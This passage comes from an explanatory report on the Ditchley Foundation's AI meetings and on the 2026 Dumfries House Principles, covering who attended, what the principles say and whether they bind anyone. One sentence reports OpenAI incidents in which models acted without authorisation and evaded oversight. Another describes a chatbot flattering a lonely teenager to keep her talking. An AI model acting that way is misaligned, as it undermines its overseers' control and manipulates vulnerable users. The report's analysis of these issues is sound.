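| Media | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 41 | 33 |

In 2023 Ditchley listed 16 guests under the United Kingdom, five under the United States and six under both. It listed four under Canada, one under both Canada and the United Kingdom, and one each under Australia, Belgium, Japan, South Korea and South Africa. Four guests had no country listed. The guests included Sir Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web; Dame Angela McLean, the British government's chief scientific adviser; and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

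The 2023 list included two people from Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, but nobody from China or from OpenAI itself, whose product had prompted much of the discussion. All seven people from government and politics worked, or had worked, in Britain, so no American or EU official took part in the discussions of American companies and European legislation. The director acknowledged that the conference had not addressed global equity and had spent too little time on security.

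The 2024 list does not give the guests' countries, but the Ditchley Foundation says they came from Britain, the United States, Canada and Singapore. Four of the six government guests worked at England's Department for Education. One guest was a vice-president of the Lumina Foundation, which gave Ditchley money that year. The only person listed as running a school was the head of Choate Rosemary Hall, a private boarding school in Connecticut. Both groups discussed which workers would lose their jobs, but neither list includes a trade union official. Ditchley had invited one to its technology conference in 2020.

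Two of the investors who attended in 2023 soon took direct roles in British policy. Ian Hogarth became chair of the government's AI taskforce that June, and Matt Clifford helped prepare the Bletchley Park summit as the prime minister's representative. Their appointments show that Ditchley was inviting people ministers would listen to, but they are weak evidence of Ditchley's influence because both men were already prominent in British technology.

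In October 2023, Ditchley and the University of California, Berkeley, hosted a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), shortly before the Bletchley summit of 1–2 November described in the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The IDAIS members were mostly AI scientists and governance scholars from China and the West. By contrast, many of the guests at the February conference were executives, investors and British officials, and none were Chinese.

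### Smaller meetings and the 2026 programme

Ditchley also held smaller meetings on narrower topics. Its April 2023 meeting with the US National Security Council was about Western investment in Chinese technology. By November 2024, officials and investors were also worried about who was investing in Western companies. The Ditchley Foundation's *Strategic Technology Investors Council Meeting (STIC)* (2024) describes a proposed "blue list" of companies whose investors had passed checks, which would let founders raise money for sensitive technology from sources that governments trusted. The council also suggested a transatlantic network for sharing chips and data among allies. In May 2025, another summit brought together Ditchley's networks on AI, climate and defence (Ditchley Foundation, 2025).

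One of the main fears of 2023 can be checked against a workshop on the news media held in September 2025. Participants in 2023 had expected a "tsunami" of synthetic content and thought labels and watermarks would be too weak to deal with it. Many commentators later predicted that AI fakes would disrupt the 2024 elections. By early 2025 the Ditchley Foundation's staff had concluded that most attempts to do this were not decisive, with the possible exception of Romania, where a court annulled a presidential election. One explanation is that people accept false stories that fit their existing beliefs, and a crude cartoon can fit those beliefs as well as a realistic video.

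The Ditchley Foundation's *The impact of AI, tech platforms and regulation on the media landscape* (2025) calls AI a "wrecking ball" for many publishers. Google and others now answer questions with AI summaries, so fewer readers visit the sites that reported the news, and publishers lose income. In 2023, participants had hoped better search and summaries might help people separate fact from fiction. Some at the 2025 workshop still thought AI answers would become more authoritative because they draw on many sources. But this depends on somebody continuing to pay for the reporting, so others wanted rules to stop AI companies from taking publishers' work without paying.

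In 2026 Ditchley returned to employment and to dependence on foreign technology. Its outlines for these meetings were written beforehand, so they describe plans rather than conclusions. The Ditchley Foundation's *AI and work* (2026) covers a February conference that was to draw lessons for the wider economy from the experience of national security, defence and science. AI had already affected these fields, but they may be a poor guide to work in a shop or a care home, since many of their staff are highly trained and governments pay for much of the work. The subject had also moved on from chatbots that assist people to agents that carry out tasks for them. In April, the LinkedIn co-founder and AI investor Reid Hoffman contributed to a broader discussion of where AI was heading, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley Science and Technology Group Discussion, Spring 2026* (2026).

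A new programme on digital sovereignty began in March. In 2024 Ditchley staff had presented national investment as a real alternative to relying on a superpower, but their *Digital sovereignty for middle powers in an age of AI* (2026) said that the cost of frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, made full self-sufficiency unrealistic. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) is more positive about "sovereign AI", but defines it broadly enough to include influencing how others develop the technology. A second Ditchley meeting followed in June, three months before the King's summit. Ditchley's *Digital sovereignty for middle powers II* (2026) describes the aim as managing vulnerability and building leverage. A country that cannot build its own frontier models may still have something that the companies and superpowers need, such as health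 data, energy or specialised parts for making chips.

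## The King's AI summit and the Dumfries House Principles, 2026

On 17 September 2026, King Charles III met AI industry leaders at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland, and the headquarters of his charity, the King's Foundation. Ditchley organised the meeting and, eleven weeks later, published ten voluntary principles it had worked out in confidential talks with people from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies.

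### The September summit

The guests included Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Sir Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind. ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, also attended, and that Buckingham Palace expected someone from Anthropic. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* had earlier listed Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI, among the likely guests. The King's Foundation's account, *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published* (D'Cruz, 2026), reported that people from civil society came too.

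The King offered several of his own views at the summit, although a royal official had told Politico beforehand that he would listen and encourage debate without doing so. He called AI's substance and pace "intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure", warned of "existential dangers" if the technology fell into the wrong hands, and asked whether people needed better means of control before it was too late. British monarchs are expected to keep out of party politics, and the King did not name any company or country.

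He asked the guests to consider what "fundamental principles" should guide AI. The Ditchley Foundation describes the question more narrowly, as whether there were principles the group could "collectively" champion so that AI would serve human dignity and benefit societies. People in the industry could answer that question by saying what they would support in public, without deciding what anyone should be forced to do.

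The summit came during a month of anxiety about AI. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a grave warning about its risks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in an essay that the industry might need to slow down, and proposed that companies and countries coordinate to do so. The day before the summit, OpenAI reported six incidents in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as acting without authorisation and evading oversight.

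Huang had criticised the call for a slowdown. In his speech at Dumfries House he argued that a company with an unsafe product should "hold it back and keep engineering". This would leave each company to judge its own products, whereas Amodei wanted companies and governments to act together. People from both Nvidia and Anthropic could support a text only if it avoided this disagreement.

Ditchley's director, James Arroyo, said the gathering would have been impossible without the King's "unique convening power". The King probably did help, since nobody from OpenAI had attended Ditchley's own conference on generative AI in February 2023. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press it also helped that Britain has a voice on AI but is not competing with the United States and China.

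That independence is less obvious in the list of contributors. The six companies that Ditchley names, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, are all American or American-owned. The unnamed "other major technology companies" it mentions may include a Chinese one, but there is no public sign of that. The King had asked the guests how to build international cooperation, and much of the argument about slowing down concerns competition between American and Chinese developers. Ditchley had brought Chinese and Western scientists together for the IDAIS meeting in October 2023.

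### From Dumfries House to Buckingham Palace

Ditchley ran further confidential discussions through the autumn, with people from government, universities, charities and philanthropy as well as the companies. The King later said there had been "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement", but also a "remarkable willingness to listen". Neither he nor Ditchley's announcement explained what the disagreements were about, so outsiders cannot tell which principles the companies wanted, which they resisted and what they got in return for agreeing. Readers of an ordinary Ditchley summary face the same difficulty, but it matters more here because the principles are supposed to guide people who took no part in the discussions.

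The King hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to mark the publication. Hassabis and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, attended. According to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026), the King said the need for responsible development had become "even more acute" since September. He hoped for "more rapid and practical implementation" of the principles, and said they were neither final nor complete.

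### The ten principles

The document is five pages long, according to Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*. Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) lists the headings, which in slightly reworded form are:

1. AI is an essential engine of human progress.
2. Prudence at the frontier is common sense.
3. AI must serve people and the environment.
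4. Power brings responsibility, and those who hold it should have to answer for it.
5. Humans must remain accountable "where stakes are ultimate".
6. The principles cover the physical world as well as the digital one.
7. Developers should design AI to be safe, honest and transparent.
8. Societies should share AI's benefits and burdens fairly.
9. AI can and should create more chances of fulfilling work that supports human dignity.
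10. AI can and should extend the benefits of education to young and disadvantaged people.

Few people would object to most of these principles, which is partly why such different companies could support them. Huang and Amodei could both accept the second, whose heading does not specify what prudence requires. For Huang, it could mean that Nvidia tests a product before selling it, and for Amodei, that the whole industry slows down.

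The heading of the fifth principle covers only accountability for the gravest matters. Some reports suggest a broader commitment: ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that under the principles humans must always be in control of AI. Accountability does not guarantee control, because a company can be held accountable for an accident that nobody could stop. But it does give the company a reason to keep control, provided that a court or regulator can impose a penalty.

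The document grew out of warnings about existential danger, but it begins by praising AI as essential to progress. It does acknowledge "potential existential risks" among the unintended consequences that developers must address. The third principle places the environment beside humanity, which fits the King's long-standing philosophy of "harmony", his term for a balance between modern society and nature.

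### What the principles would mean in practice

Each heading comes with a set of more specific "practical implications". The most concrete, as Thesis9 reports from Politico's coverage, is that people should be able to appeal to a human when AI plays a part in decisions with the gravest consequences for them, in areas such as health, justice, education and security. If an AI system refused a patient a treatment, for example, the patient could ask a doctor to review the case.

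British and European data protection law already gives people some right to human intervention when a significant decision is fully automated. The fifth principle appears to go further, because it applies even when AI is only involved in the decision. But an appeal is only useful if the person hearing it is able to overrule the automated result. A doctor with two minutes per case and no explanation of the result will usually approve it. The Post Office scandal, which came up at Ditchley in 2024, showed how little an appeal achieves when nobody can examine the software. The fifth principle therefore depends heavily on the seventh, which calls for transparency.

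For some decisions an appeal would come too late. According to Faisal, decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human from the start. Taken literally, this rules out weapons that select and attack people without a human decision. The rule is one of the few statements in the document that someone could clearly break. But armed forces choose how they use weapons, and a voluntary text does not bind them. An AI company could apply the rule only by refusing to supply certain systems or by writing limits into its contracts.

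The document also calls for particular protection for children and vulnerable adults against manipulation by AI. Manipulation is harder to identify than a missing appeal process. A chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager to keep her talking may never tell her anything false, and its maker could call this friendliness. Companies would need to agree on a test, such as whether a product encourages children to stay when they try to end a conversation.

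The text acknowledges growing local opposition to data centres. It warns that infrastructure built without community engagement, or in ways that harm the environment, may not be environmentally or politically sustainable. This is more a prediction about careless developers than a duty to behave well. A company could satisfy it by holding a public meeting and then building what it had planned, unchanged. Faisal reports that the principle on fair shares extends to AI's use of energy, water and land, which at least gives residents figures to ask for.

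The document also states that no person, company or country should gain unchecked power through AI, though a company accused of having too much can usually point to competitors, courts or its own board as checks. It calls for employers to protect the entry-level roles in which young people start their careers. But employers have little reason to train beginners whom competitors can then hire, as participants at Ditchley's 2024 conference on work heard. The principle does not change that incentive, and most of the employers who will decide whether to protect these roles had no part in writing it.

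### Did the companies sign?

Reports of the launch differ on what the companies agreed to do. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, an article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, LaCasse calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories and says the text contains commitments by developers. The Ditchley Foundation says only that participants from the companies were among those who helped develop the principles.

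Ditchley's wording is safer to follow. Faisal reports that the document has no list of signatories, and KBY Technologies' *Dumfries House Principles* also found none confirmed. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's work with national governments, said "we welcome" the principles, which is a public endorsement but not a promise to follow them. Thesis9 explains clearly that the text is voluntary, but still refers to "signatories" and to companies that have "put their names to" it.

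The distinction matters to anyone who wants to hold the companies to the text. The Dumfries House Principles have no named signatories or deadlines. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, by contrast, 16 named companies promised to publish frameworks explaining how they would manage severe risks, so outsiders could check which of them had done so. LaCasse describes a newer American example, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which the White House and leading developers agreed in September 2026. Companies are to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators by 31 December, and internal controls and independent compliance committees by 31 January 2027. It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline, but the failure would be publicly known.

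The principles are nevertheless a considerable departure for Ditchley. It worked out a text with the participants in confidence, then published it instead of a Director's note. It also named six of the companies involved and published supportive statements from named people. Huang's speech in September was reported the same day.

The principles have more authority than a Director's note because well-known people back them, but they reveal much less about what those people think of one another's ideas. A Director's note can record disagreement, as the 2023 note did on whether to slow down generative AI, while a common text usually includes only what nobody refused to accept.

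### The case for the principles

Hassabis said he valued the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to ask what values people want to live by and how countries should work together. His point has some merit, because legislators have to know what they want to protect before they can write a law, and regulators need some account of fairness or dignity when a new product fits none of the existing rules. He also said that safety and security research needed ten times the resources and talent it had, and that time to get the science right was running out.

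Osborne said that developers had a duty to let safety set "the pace of progress" and to keep people in control. Letting safety set the pace would require OpenAI to delay a model whenever its safety work fell behind. The remark therefore goes further than the second principle, and journalists can quote it to OpenAI the next time it rushes a release.

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, gave the most practical account of the next steps. He wants companies to be clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. He also wants them to keep testing and monitoring systems as they change, and to be able to intervene when something goes wrong. A company could begin by naming the person responsible for each stage. Then, if a hospital's AI tool started to miss tumours after an update, it would be clear whether the developer or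 the hospital should have caught the problem.

Public principles can also put pressure on companies without a court. Thesis9 gives the example of a company that welcomed the principles and later removed any route to a human appeal. Campaigners could compare the company's statement with its conduct. This works best for the specific implications, because nobody could show that a company had failed to do something as general as treating AI as an essential engine of progress.

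The praise is weak evidence that the speakers' companies will change anything. Hassabis and Osborne work for companies that helped to develop the text, and they had reason to be polite at a royal occasion. Tim Berners-Lee, who called the principles "timely", had attended Ditchley's 2023 conference. Their remarks are still useful evidence that senior people were willing to be publicly associated with the principles.

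### The case against relying on them

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, welcomed the principles but doubted that they were enough. According to Thesis9, he criticised governments for courting AI companies with incentives while the companies warn about their own products. He also argued that companies can no longer behave as though they alone decide what happens, citing recent cyberattacks and warnings that AI could soon undermine the encryption that protects data online. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency had urged AI laboratories that same week to pause some cryptography research.

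Nobody is responsible for checking whether companies follow the principles, and there is no penalty for ignoring them. Competition makes this worse, because a company that delays a model for safety reasons may lose customers to one that does not, even if executives at both sincerely support prudence. Unlike a voluntary principle, a law can remove that disadvantage by making both companies wait.

The companies also helped write the standards by which others are supposed to judge them. They know more about the technology than anyone else, so a text written without them would probably have been worse and easy for them to disown. But they also had an interest in keeping the text general. Ditchley's guests had wondered in 2020 who could choose the delegates to a constitutional convention for technology. The royal invitation in 2026 got people to attend, but it didn't give them a public mandate.

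*The Times* nicknamed the principles the "Machina Carta", after Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. The comparison overstates their force. Magna Carta authorised 25 barons to seize the king's castles if he broke his word, but the Pope still annulled it within about ten weeks. It had lasting force only because later kings reissued it and it became part of the law. Legislators will have to do something similar if the principles are to matter in the same way.

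Ditchley answers that the principles describe values and limits "against which we might judge our choices" and are meant to help people ask the right questions, not to prescribe a regulatory system. It also concedes that they cannot resolve every philosophical question, including what form AI should ultimately take. Hassabis is firm that AI should be a tool, and he opposes building an "unaccountable, fully autonomous, or conscious entity". A company that wants to build such an entity could still endorse most of the ten headings.

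This corrects anyone who mistakes the principles for a set of rules, but it doesn't address Russell's complaint that the situation now requires rules. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody uses the principles as a reason to postpone legislation. Constantin (2026) notes in *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* that Ditchley intends the values for governments as well as companies, so legislators could treat them as a starting point.

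### Britain's G20 presidency

Burnham has his own plan for binding governments more closely. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in January 2027, and he wants to use it to negotiate a global agreement on AI for leaders to approve at their Manchester summit that November. On 30 November 2026 he told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a "dangerous tipping point" and could escape human control. He has also warned that waiting until the summit would be too slow, so he will presumably need an earlier agreement among a smaller group of countries.

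The King's initiative is separate from this, but its text could be useful to British negotiators. People from several leading American companies have already accepted the wording, which might make it easier for the US government to do the same. G20 leaders set a precedent in 2019 when they welcomed AI principles based on work by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those principles already called for human-centred, transparent and accountable AI, and were not binding either.

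Another general statement would therefore add little. The specific parts of the Dumfries House text, such as keeping decisions to kill in human hands, would be new and useful in a G20 agreement, but governments are most likely to resist them because they would restrict what states themselves can do. The government of China, a G20 member, may also see little reason to adopt a text whose named corporate contributors are all American or American-owned.
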